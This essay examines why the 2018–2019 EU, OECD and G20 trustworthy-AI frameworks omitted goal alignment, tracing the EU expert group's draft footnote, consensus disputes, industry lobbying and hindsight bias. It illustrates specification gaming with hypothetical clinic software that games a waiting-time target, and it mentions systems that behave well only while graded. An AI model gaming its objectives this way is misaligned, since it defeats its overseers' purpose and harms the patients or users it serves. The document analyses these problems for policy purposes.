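# Whether leaving goal alignment out of the 2018–2019 trustworthy AI frameworks was a defensible choice

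## What the 2018–2019 frameworks left out and how to judge the choice

A trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) framework is an official or widely adopted text that lists the properties an AI system should have to deserve trust. Several public bodies wrote such frameworks in 2018 and 2019. The most influential came from a group of experts advising the European Commission, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, and from the G20 group of large economies. All three include transparency, robustness, fairness and accountability, but none names goal alignment as a property of its own.

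A system has goal alignment, or "alignment" for short, when what it pursues matches what its designers or users intend. Here, a system "pursues" a result if its choices push toward that result, whether or not the system has a mind.

Suppose a clinic buys software to run its appointment book. The managers want patients to see a doctor sooner, so they set a target of less than two weeks for the average time between booking and appointment. The software adjusts its own rules by trial and error and ends up releasing only a few slots at a time, all for the next few days, because that lowers the average fastest. Callers who find nothing free have to ring again the following week, and their wait is measured only from when they get a booking. The average drops to nine days while patients wait longer than before, although nobody attacked the software and nothing broke. AI researchers call this specification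 gaming, meaning behaviour that scores well on the objective a system was given while defeating its purpose. Misalignment can also arise when the written target is sound, if the system learns to pursue something else that correlated with the target in the training data.

### The three texts

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies, trade unions and consumer organisations, among others. Smuha, who coordinated the group, recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it had nine months to write ethics guidelines, its rules called for consensus, and its mandate was for voluntary guidance only. The members started from fundamental rights, drew from them four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability), and turned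 those into seven more concrete requirements. They presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019. The Commission's official page on the document, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), gives each requirement in a few lines.

Six weeks later, on 22 May, ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, with five principles at its core. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). In June the G20 (2019) declared that it "supports" a set of principles for trustworthy AI and "takes note of" the accompanying policy recommendations. The G20 ministers took their non-binding principles from the OECD's, as Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* reported.

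| Text | Date | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Guidelines of the expert group (European Commission) | 8 April 2019 | Human oversight and agency; robustness and safety; data governance and privacy; transparency; fairness, diversity and non-discrimination; well-being of society and the environment; accountability |
| OECD Principles | 22 May 2019 | Well-being, sustainable development and growth that includes everyone; fairness and human-centred values; transparency and explainability; safety, security and robustness; accountability |
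| G20 Principles | 9 June 2019 | The same five as the OECD's |

The G20 ministers borrowed their list, so the three frameworks in the table that leave out alignment represent only two separate pieces of drafting. Smuha recounts that after the expert group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018, its members argued until their last meeting about a related question: whether the text should treat two kinds of possible future AI as a risk, machines able to learn any intellectual task a human can and machines that act on their own moral judgements.

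### Why oversight, robustness and human values are not alignment

Some of the properties in the table sound as if they already cover the clinic's problem. Each does cover a part of it.

The Guidelines describe three forms of human oversight. A human "in the loop" can step in at every decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system as it runs, and a human "in command" decides whether and how to use it. At the clinic, a receptionist in the loop would see a series of unobjectionable bookings, and a supervisor on the loop would see an average of nine days and be pleased with it. Only the manager in command would have reason to ask whether that average measures the right thing, and answering would take information from outside the dashboard, for instance from patients who gave up calling. Oversight therefore lets someone stop or change a system whose goal is wrong, but that person has to learn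 that the goal is wrong from another source.

For robustness, the expert group wanted systems that resist attack, have a fallback plan, and are accurate, reliable and reproducible. These qualities matter for alignment, because a system that pursues the right goal in testing but drifts from it under unusual conditions is of little use. But a system can have all of them and still consistently pursue the wrong goal. The clinic's software could hit its target every week, despite staff shortages and attempted break-ins, and making it more robust would only make it cause harm more reliably.

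The experts placed four headings under robustness, which Smuha lists as resilience to attack and security, fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. None of them includes an instruction to compare the target a system was given with the purpose that target was supposed to serve, which is the comparison the clinic failed to make. A conscientious engineer could still read alignment into any of three broader phrases. The full Guidelines explain robustness partly as systems reliably behaving as intended, the Commission's page gives the prevention of unintentional harm as a reason for it, and the OECD governments similarly asked that systems "function appropriately".

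Respect for human values is perhaps the easiest to confuse with alignment, since researchers often describe alignment as giving machines human values. The OECD text places the duty on people. Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations* summarises it as a call on AI actors, meaning the organisations and individuals who build or run AI systems, to put in place mechanisms that support design in line with the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity. The principle settles what people ought to intend, which alignment leaves open. A system that serves a bigot's intentions is aligned with its user but still violates the principle. However, the principle does not address whether a system will behave as people intend. The clinic's managers had decent values and wrote them into a project plan, but the software still optimised the wrong number.

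The clinic could have answered every question on the list truthfully and passed. The Guidelines also call for traceable decisions and auditable systems, and the properties together might well have exposed the trick if a diligent auditor had the clinic's logs, a concern for social well-being and the authority to act. This is plausible for simple software with a legible log, but the auditor would still have had to think of a question that was not on the list.

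### Three questions that decide the matter

The frameworks left out goal alignment, but that omission was not necessarily wrong. Official texts omit many things for good reasons, including lack of evidence, lack of time and the need to get 52 people to agree. Whether this omission was defensible depends on three questions.

Whether the choice was reasonable depends on what the drafters had read or could easily have found by early 2019, and on their constraints: the nine-month deadline, a second report due soon afterwards, and the consensus rule. A reasonable drafter weighs the size of a possible harm and the effect of mentioning it, as well as its probability. A risk that most experts thought remote might still have merited a sentence if the possible harm was large and the sentence had little downside, but leaving it out might have been reasonable if the sentence would have discredited the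 text.

Whether including goal alignment would have produced duties that someone could carry out and check depends on the type of duty. An outcome duty requires a result, such as "the system's goals shall be aligned". A process duty requires stated steps, such as testing and documenting, whatever the result. A review duty requires reassessing a risk at set intervals or when a stated event occurs. For the clinic, the outcome duty would be that the software must serve the patients' interest in seeing a doctor soon, which is hard to dispute but also hard to inspect. A process duty might be to check the software against a figure it was never given, such as the time from a patient's first call to the consultation, and to keep the result on file. A review duty might be to repeat the check every year and after each major update.

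Some of the seven requirements on the list were not easy to verify either. One is that AI systems should benefit all human beings, "including future generations", which nobody had a way to measure in 2019. The expert group attached a list of assessment questions to its requirements, opened it to trial from June to December 2019, and issued a revised version only in July 2020. Anyone who defends leaving alignment out because it was vague has to show that it was vaguer than the listed requirements, or that its vagueness did more damage.

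One question is whether leaving out goal alignment caused later gaps in the rules for general-purpose AI models, especially frontier models. General-purpose models can perform many different tasks and be built into many products, and frontier models are those at or near the highest capability of their time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns systems to risk classes largely by intended purpose, meaning the use for which a provider supplies them. A model with no single use fits badly into this scheme, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including rules on systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable of them.

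To show that leaving out alignment changed the later law, one would have to show that the law's drafters worked from the 2019 requirements and that an eighth requirement, on alignment, would have led them to write something different. On the first point, the European Commission confirms at least that the seven requirements were guiding its legislative steps on AI. The second is harder to establish because it is counterfactual, and the order of events alone is not enough to support it. The OECD text illustrates some of this difficulty. In May 2024 the member governments added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour", and another on uses outside a system's intended purpose. Critics can take these additions as proof of a gap in the 2019 version, while defenders can answer that governments fixed a voluntary text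 within five years once they had a reason to.

### Hindsight and the quality of decisions

Anyone who considers these questions today knows, as the drafters did not, that general-purpose models came into wide use within four years of the Guidelines. Such knowledge can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the original experiment in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and its outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage.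 Each of four other groups also read a final sentence presenting a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read a false ending. Students given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British won. False endings also raised estimates, with the chance of a Gurkha victory put at 21.3% by students given no ending and 38.4% by those told that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one students gave an outcome a higher chance if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

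The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, those who were given no ending rated it 4.28, while those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78. An early research paper on misaligned goals could similarly seem more important in hindsight than it did in 2018, when it was one of hundreds of documents on AI ethics that a busy committee might have read.

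Fischhoff then asked new participants to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. This reduced the average shift only slightly, to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to guess what other students, who did not know it, had answered. They credited those students with foresight in 14 of 16 cases. This experiment is the closest to the present problem of working out what a group of other people could have seen.

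The size of the effect is less settled than the paper's fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect in 2021 with 890 participants (0.60 standard deviations). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failed replication, from 2024, reports its result in almost the same words as the Brazilian study, so the two may not be independent. However, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that the bias has been found in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, from medical diagnosis to court cases. This evidence justifies care, though it doesn't justify dismissing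 every critic of the expert group as biased by hindsight. According to the same review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. Here, that means working from documents dated before April 2019.

A related error is to judge a decision by its outcome, which people do even when the probabilities are beyond dispute. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician chose a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023),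 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect, which held even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

The decision to operate was equally sound or unsound in both versions. By the same reasoning, harm from a misaligned system in the 2020s would not show that the drafters chose badly in 2019, and an absence of harm would not show that they chose well, since they may have been careless and lucky. But Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect that warning signs were available. Harm would therefore be a reason to look for those signs, and the case against the drafters would depend on whether any were found.

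Fischhoff concluded that surprises are inevitable where information is limited, and that it is unfair to castigate people for errors in a fallible system without doing something to improve the system. On this view, it would be unfair simply to blame the drafters for failing to foresee a problem. They could still be faulted if they did not arrange for someone to revise the text, since people who know they are writing under uncertainty can do that. Smuha described the Guidelines as a living document and a starting point for debate, but the expert group's mandate ended in July 2020, fifteen months after it presented them.

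## How the EU expert group wrote alignment into its draft and took it out

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote about alignment only in a footnote in its draft of 18 December 2018. The footnote belonged to a short passage on dangers in the distant future, which the members argued over until March. By the time the final Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019, they had shortened the passage and dropped the footnote. Alignment was therefore never a candidate for the list of requirements, and most of the argument that led to its removal was about other issues.

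### The passage in the draft

The draft had ten requirements for trustworthy AI, compared with seven in the final text, and alignment was not one of the ten. The footnote appears before them, in a list of "critical concerns", meaning uses of AI that might violate the group's principles. Four of these already existed or were expected soon: identifying people without their consent, machines that pass for humans, official scoring of citizens' conduct, and weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Section 5.5 added a fifth, for potential longer-term concerns.

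The members began section 5.5 by admitting that it was "highly controversial" among them and that they had not agreed on how far its contents were a concern. They asked the public for help on this point. They reasoned that current AI works only in narrow domains and depends on engineers to set its targets, but that one can imagine other kinds of danger in the longer term. Because some of these dangers could do very great harm, the members thought it sensible to keep them in view and spend some resources on learning more about them, even though they are speculative and may be very unlikely.

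The section has three examples, each with a footnote. One is artificial consciousness, meaning AI with subjective experience, which the members feared could suffer on a large scale and might have a claim to rights. Another is the artificial moral agent, a system that makes its own moral judgements and acts on them, and so might take responsibility away from humans. The last is a general AI that improves itself without supervision, by developing more powerful successors. In footnote 20 the members warned that such a system "might lose alignment with human values". This could happen even if the designers had carefully built those values in, because nothing would ensure that the system's goals survived such a complex process.

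That is a narrow account of misalignment. It assumes that the designers set the right goal at the start and that the system later rewrites itself without anyone checking whether the new version still has the same goal. At the clinic with the appointment software, by contrast, the managers chose a target that did not serve their purpose, and the software optimized for it from the first day. This kind of misalignment can occur without self-improvement or general intelligence.

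The members also wrote in footnote 20 that the danger did not yet apply to current AI, and they expressly excluded systems that improve their internal models by gathering experience. The clinic's software falls under that exclusion. A manager who had read the footnote would have concluded, wrongly, that alignment was a problem for other people in the distant future. Keeping the footnote word for word would have put the term into an official text while steering readers away from the form of the problem they could already encounter.

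Two other passages in the draft come closer to that everyday form, although neither contains the word. In the requirement on human oversight, the members wrote that systems with more autonomy need more testing and stricter governance, and that systems must "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". A feedback signal is information a learning system receives about how well it has done. A system may get one after every action during development but rarely or never after release, and if it behaved well only because someone was grading it, it may then stop. Similarly, under the requirement on human autonomy, systems meant to help a user must promote the user's own preferences and make the user's well-being, as the user defines it, central to how they work. An engineer could have taken this to mean that a music app should not quietly optimise for hours of listening.

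The members did not warn that either passage was controversial. They gave such warnings only in the section on critical concerns, most strongly in section 5.5.

### What the members kept

The final Guidelines cover the long-term concerns in one short paragraph on page 35, with two footnotes (76 and 77). The members kept the opening claim about narrow AI and its engineers, and the argument that improbable dangers deserve attention if the harm could be large, but they changed much of the rest.

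| | Draft, section 5.5 | Final text, page 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, self-improving general AI | The same kinds of system, with superintelligence added, all in one footnote |
| Reasons for concern | A footnote on each example | None |
| Alignment with human values | Self-improving general AI might lose it | No mention |
| Members' view of the examples | No agreement on how far they raise concerns | Some accept them as examples, many others think them unrealistic |
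| Recommended response | Keep them in view and invest in reducing the uncertainty | Keep them in view and make "regular assessments" |
| Rare, high-impact events ("black swans") | Science cannot compute their probability | Estimates of their probability are highly uncertain |

Some early accounts overstated the change. The journalists Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the section on long-term risks had disappeared completely, leaving a hint in a footnote. The paragraph above the footnote also survived. The final text names several feared technologies and says that many experts do not believe in them, but it no longer gives any explanation of why people fear them.

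Alignment probably dropped out because the members shortened the footnotes, rather than because they made a decision about alignment. The draft gave loss of alignment as the reason to worry about self-improving AI, rather than listing it as a separate concern. When the members reduced three explanatory footnotes to a list that only named the concerns, they cut the mention of alignment along with the explanations.

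### The argument over general AI

More than 500 commenters responded to the draft during the six weeks it was open to the public. Smuha writes that they contradicted each other on several topics, most blatantly on whether, and in what terms, the Guidelines should raise concerns about general AI and artificial moral agents. The comments did not settle the matter, because the commenters were split in much the same way as the group's members who had asked for their advice.

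The consultation changed the text on other topics, because the commenters agreed with each other. Many asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Others thought the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow, and the members accepted that a framework should apply to all AI used in Europe, wherever it was made. On general AI, the members were still split into the same two camps after the consultation, and they had less time left.

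The consultation closed on 1 February 2019. The group then met on 14 and 28 February and, for the last time before it adopted the Guidelines, on 18 and 19 March. According to Smuha, the group discussed general AI and artificial moral agents more than any other point, and was still debating them in the last hour of the March meeting.

The group was to settle such debates by consensus and vote only if members could not agree. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Every member signed and nobody dissented, although according to a statement on the first page, not every member agrees with every sentence.

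Rules like these tend to produce cuts. A member who strongly dislikes a paragraph can threaten to withhold a signature, and the others then have to weigh that paragraph against the whole document. The threat is less effective for getting something added, since few people would refuse to sign a forty-page document because it lacked a footnote. Smuha mentions one other point as among the most controversial, the principle of beneficence, or "do good". It was the first of five principles in the draft and is not among the four in the final text. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they are consistent with members cutting items to reach agreement, whatever the items' merits.

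Klöver and Fanta report that two members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document. The claim is plausible but not established, since it rests on this one article. Klöver and Fanta had interviewed Thomas Metzinger, the member who did most to defend the passage in public, and other members of the group, but they do not say who told them about the threat, and they print no reply from Dignum or Floridi.

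If Floridi and Dignum did threaten to leave, the others had good reason to give way. The draft's five principles came from a project called AI4People, which the members credited with both proposing and justifying them. Floridi is the first author of the project's 2018 paper, and Dignum is a co-author. If they had left in March, within weeks of the official launch, the group would have lost two of the people whose work its first chapter was based on.

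A month after the Guidelines appeared, Floridi published his own view of them in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*. He defended them against complaints that they were weak because nobody could enforce them and unhelpful because they were too general. As an example of such complaints, he cited a newspaper article in which Metzinger also charged that the Guidelines ignore long-term risks. Floridi did not respond to that charge, and he wrote nothing about general AI or any threat to withdraw.

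Floridi did not give his reasons, but the rest of his commentary offers a little evidence about them. He argued that nobody should test AI on people or the environment by trial and error, and that innovating first and repairing the damage later could do great harm. Someone with these views would have little reason to oppose checking whether a system's objective serves its purpose. If Floridi did object to section 5.5, it seems more likely that he objected to its discussion of conscious and self-improving machines than to caution about what a system is optimising. This inference rests on one short article, and there is no comparable evidence for Dignum.

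### Metzinger's charge against industry

Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented some 800 European universities in the expert group, and he blames business. In the article that Floridi cited, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints in part, he called the Guidelines lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague, but also the best text on the subject in the world. He saw the talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for a large investment strategy. Two years later, in an interview in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he said that business representatives above all had stifled the more serious ethical approaches at the outset.

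Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, recalled working with Metzinger on some passages towards the end of the process, but they did not succeed in influencing the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed that industry was cultivating ethical debates to delay regulation. He also quoted Metzinger's verdict that the Guidelines' substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Häggström was not a member of the expert group, so his agreement adds little about what happened in its meetings.

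The group's membership makes the charge credible at first sight. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and three from lobbying associations, which gave industry half the seats. Four members were ethics experts. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, thought that industry dominated the group. She pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by an employee, by the lobbying association Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

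The best evidence of industry pressure concerns a different dispute, over "red lines". The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to work out which uses of AI Europe should rule out. They held workshops and drew up a list, from which Klöver and Fanta give as examples research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that hides what it is. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that numerous industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed. Pachl gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger, a university philosopher, and Pachl, a consumer advocate, came from different camps, and both "red lines" and "non-negotiable" did disappear from the text.

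These red lines match the first four critical concerns in the draft. They covered things that companies and governments were already selling, buying or building, so the red lines could cost firms money. Long-term concerns didn't threaten anyone's sales in 2019, but companies might still have disliked them because alarming talk could frighten customers or invite regulation. Pachl did say that industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI in general. That motive is weaker, though, and neither Pachl nor Metzinger is quoted as saying that industry forced the cut in section 5.5.

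Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including whether to list general AI as a concern, members often did not divide by stakeholder group, which suggests that industry was not driving this dispute. As the group's coordinator, she had an interest in defending its work, and she makes the remark while arguing that no single interest could impose its views. But she was in a position to know, and she was open about how bitter this disagreement was. Klöver and Fanta unintentionally support her account in their report. The two people they name as threatening to withdraw were academics, and both were among the few members known for their work on ethics.

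Floridi disclosed in his commentary that Google Europe, itself a member of the expert group, had funded some of his research on the ethical impact of automation and algorithms, as had the EU and the UK Research Council. Klöver and Fanta add that he had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board. These links give some reason to suspect industry influence behind his reported objection, but showing it would require some sign that the money affected his view of general AI. A philosopher could find conscious machines far-fetched without industry funding, and Metzinger himself told the journalists that the scenarios were very unlikely.

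Lack of time, rather than business lobbying, is enough to explain one of the losses on Metzinger's list, the case studies. In the draft, the members had promised to develop several as examples of how to adapt the assessment list to particular uses of AI. Smuha explains that the group planned to try the list out on a few use cases before releasing the final document but did not have time. Lack of time may also have played some part in the treatment of section 5.5. With another three months, the group might have found a wording for the long-term concerns that both camps could accept.

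In the 2021 interview, Metzinger gave professorships in applied ethics as an example of what he had failed to get through, and he described autonomous weapons as a major point of contention. He did not mention general AI. He may still have cared about it, since he was answering an interviewer's questions within a two-page limit, but his broad statement about business cannot be counted as testimony on this particular cut. The charge of industry influence is well supported for the red lines and poorly supported for the passage that contained alignment. Industry members may still have mostly opposed section 5.5, and their numbers may have helped to remove it, since dividing lines that "often" ignored the stakeholder groups may sometimes have followed them.

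### What the Cambridge centre asked for

Of the 500 commenters, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, was the one most likely to ask for alignment. Two of its researchers, Avin and Belfield, sent a detailed reply, *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft*. They praised the list of requirements and called two of them, robustness and safety, crucial. People would not call a bridge trustworthy, they wrote, unless it was reliable and able to withstand attack, and also safe for its users and surroundings. They said the group should keep the two as "stand-alone requirements" because researchers study them in separate fields.

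They did not ask for a requirement on alignment or comment on section 5.5, where the members had made clear that they wanted advice. Most of their reply consisted of methods that the group might add to its guidance, taken largely from a February 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that they had written with 24 other experts. The methods include having specialists attack one's own system to find its weak points, reporting flaws privately before publishing them, building security features into AI chips, and protecting employees who report problems. All of them are mainly defences against people who would misuse or break into a system, and they would not have changed the clinic's software.

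Avin and Belfield made one proposal that comes nearer, formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system will operate as intended. Engineers had already done this for some complex software, including a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and the core of an operating system. Such a proof shows that the software meets a written specification, but it can't show that the specification captures what people want. If the clinic had specified a waiting time of under two weeks, measured from when the patient gets a booking, a verifier could have proved that the software would always meet that target, however long patients had waited to get the booking.

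The two researchers also advised against framing AI as a "robot apocalypse". They found the opposite story, of effortless automated plenty, just as lacking, and suggested that "dual-use", the idea that the same technology can help or harm, might be more productive. They may have left alignment out to avoid sounding alarmist, but their reply is not enough to establish that. They may simply have been writing about the subject of their latest report, in answer to the group's request for further methods. Either way, the members received a long and friendly submission from specialists in catastrophic risk that gave them no reason to think alignment belonged on the list.

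The expert group did not adopt the submission's one structural request. The final text combines robustness and safety into a single requirement, as part of a general reduction from ten requirements to seven.

### Whether the members rejected alignment or its packaging

The draft raised alignment alongside conscious machines, machines with their own morality and machines that produce more powerful machines. Quite possibly, the members objected to those other topics rather than alignment itself. Smuha's account supports this view. She writes that the importance of assessing long-term risks was widely accepted in the group, but that members disagreed about whether general AI and artificial moral agents could count as such risks. She does not mention alignment when describing the dispute. Klöver and Fanta do not mention it either, and describe the removed section as being about systems that become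 independent or develop consciousness or a morality of their own.

The sentence about feedback signals is further evidence that the members were not hostile to the idea that a machine's behaviour might differ from what people intend. In it, they included in an ordinary requirement that systems keep behaving as intended when they get less guidance. This is one part of alignment, and neither Smuha nor the journalists record any dispute over it. In their final explanation of robustness, the members also accepted the idea of systems reliably behaving as intended.

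Some of the evidence fits this less well. As far as the published accounts show, nobody proposed alignment to the group on its own, for instance as a sentence asking designers to check that a system's objective serves the purpose behind it. The members therefore had no chance to accept it, and we can only guess that they would have. Some might have found it too vague, or thought that robustness already covered it. Others might have recognised the word from footnote 20 and suspected that the general AI debate was coming back under another name. After months of argument, that suspicion would have been natural even among members who had nothing against the idea itself.

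The group's own members chose to put alignment in section 5.5, tie it to recursive self-improvement, and state that it did not concern current systems. They then had three months in which any of them could have moved it to the requirement on robustness, where it would have needed no assumptions about general AI. Those who defended the long-term passage seem to have defended all of it, and its opponents had no reason to look for a part worth saving.

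The group probably rejected a set of predictions about future machines and lost alignment as a by-product. If so, the members did not examine the problem of misaligned goals and dismiss it, which partly excuses them. But a committee that weighs a risk and decides to leave it out has at least done its job, and these members appear not to have noticed that the speculative material included a practical problem. Whether they should have noticed depends on what they could have read by then about current systems that pursue the wrong goal. Whether they were right to fear that talk of superintelligence would damage the document is a separate question.

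### The call for regular assessments

In the final paragraph on long-term concerns, the members added a call for regular assessments of these topics, because the possible impact was high and the uncertainty large. For the losing side, this was the most valuable part of the compromise. Regular review suits this kind of dispute because people who think a danger is unrealistic can still agree to look at it again in two years, knowing the review will be short if they are right.

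As worded, though, the call for regular assessments was hardly a duty. The members did not say who should carry them out or how often. They specified no event that would trigger one, such as the release of a system able to do many unrelated tasks, and no standard for deciding when the danger had become realistic. They also dropped the draft's proposal to invest resources in reducing the uncertainty, which would at least have funded some work on the question.

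It is not clear that anyone ever made such an assessment because of this paragraph. There were three obvious occasions to do so in the following fifteen months, the first being the group's second report, the policy and investment recommendations of 26 June 2019. Klöver and Fanta report that the members had suspended their discussion of legislation in November 2018 because they feared they would not finish the Guidelines. That left them eleven weeks after the Guidelines' launch to complete the second report. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had taken opposite sides in the red lines dispute, were jointly responsible for the draft.

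Smuha, the group's coordinator, writes that in these recommendations the group called for exploring binding rules on the "critical concerns" from the Guidelines. Long-term concerns were formally included because they appeared under that heading. But the obligations she lists as options are traceability, auditability and oversight before a system goes into use, for systems that can significantly affect people's lives, and she describes no review of general AI. Her examples of the critical concerns are covert AI, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons, which suggests that even she was not thinking of the long-term paragraph when she used the phrase.

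The group did recommend creating 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, which could have hosted the assessments. The professors would, among other things, have convened public debates. The following spring, two of the group's members, Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had ignored the idea.

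Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's article was about the next occasion for a reassessment, the Commission's White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, which set out its plans for legislation. They said the Commission wrote it without direct input from the expert group, did not wait for the group's final results, and left the members to read about it in the press. If so, the group had no opportunity to use the White Paper for a reassessment, and the Commission was responsible for any failure to include one. They criticized the White Paper for dividing sectors crudely into high-risk and low-risk, leaving out ethics, and not mentioning autonomous weapons. They also objected that levels of risk change over time, which is similar to the reasoning behind regular assessments. But they did not list long-term risks among the omissions or remind the Commission that its own experts had asked for these to be reviewed.

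The group's last occasion to review general AI before its mandate ended was the revised assessment list of July 2020, but the list was an unlikely place for it. Its questions fall under the seven requirements, and a company answers them about a particular system it builds or uses. The long-term paragraph was never part of a requirement, so companies trying out the list would not have brought it up.

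## Whether speculative content discredits an official text

In April 2018, two months before the Commission set up its expert group, more than 150 experts criticized the European Parliament over one clause about the legal status of robots. The clause drew far more attention than the dozens of practical proposals around it. This was a recent warning for the group's members when they argued over their passage on long-term concerns, but it is weaker evidence for keeping speculation out of official texts than it first seems.

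### What the Parliament asked for

The clause comes from the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses (EU Reporter, 2017). Members passed the resolution by a wide margin, although the published counts differ. EU Reporter gives 396 votes to 123, while the summary on the Parliament's website, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138.

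The members worried mainly about compensation. Someone injured by a robot that learns from its own experience may be unable to trace the harm to a mistake by the manufacturer, programmer or owner. In paragraph 59 the members asked the Commission to study all possible legal solutions, and gave six examples. Five dealt with insurance, compensation funds and registration. The last was to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", so that the most sophisticated autonomous ones could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Supporters compared this to the status of a company, which can be sued although it isn't human.

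The members did not ask for a law creating electronic persons. The annex setting out what they wanted in a directive does not mention the idea, and in paragraph 56 they wrote that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. They also toned down the clause on electronic persons. The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) would have given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations" and let a compensation fund receive donations and payments for a robot's services. The members dropped both provisions from the final version and added the words "in the long run" and "possibly".

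The rest of the resolution is long and mostly practical. The members wanted a register of advanced robots, a "black box" in those robots to record the logic behind their decisions, and a European agency with technical and legal expertise. They also covered self-driving cars, drones, care robots and surgical robots. They attached a voluntary code of ethics for engineers and a model licence under which designers should build in kill switches, make decisions traceable, and ensure that people can tell a robot from a human. Several of these are process duties that someone could carry out and check, for example by pressing a kill switch to see whether the robot stops.

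### The letter against electronic persons

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the open letter. In her call for signatures, SIDO's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she explained that the Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and might include legal personality for robots. The number of signatories grew quickly, from 156 in 14 European countries just before publication (Delcker, 2018, *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*) to 257 by 8 June (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). They included computer scientists, law professors, company heads, ethicists and health specialists. The best known included the roboticist Noel Sharkey and, as Gizmodo reported, Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The Commission appointed Chatila to the expert group soon afterwards.

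The signatories rejected the claim that nobody could prove liability for damage done by a self-learning robot. They thought it was based on an "overvaluation" of what even the best robots could do, a superficial understanding of machine learning, and a view of robots distorted by science fiction and sensational news.

They also made a legal argument, which UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* printed in full. They thought that none of the three existing models for a robot's legal status works. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would have human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with the rights of humans. The status of a company presupposes people who represent and direct it, and a robot has none. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, still needs a human trustee, so it would leave open who is liable.

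In Delcker's report, two of them also questioned the motives behind the proposal. Nevejans said that legal personhood would erase manufacturers' responsibility, and Sharkey called the proposal "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". This objection would apply even if robots were as capable as the Parliament feared.

Delvaux, the Luxembourg member who had led the work on the resolution, answered that the experts had read only part of it. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she pointed out that the Parliament had asked only for a study, and said she preferred to place liability on whoever could best prevent the risk. Her complaint was fair about the clause's status, but it hardly applied to Nevejans, who had written a detailed study of the draft for Delvaux's committee.

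### What the Commission took up and what it dropped

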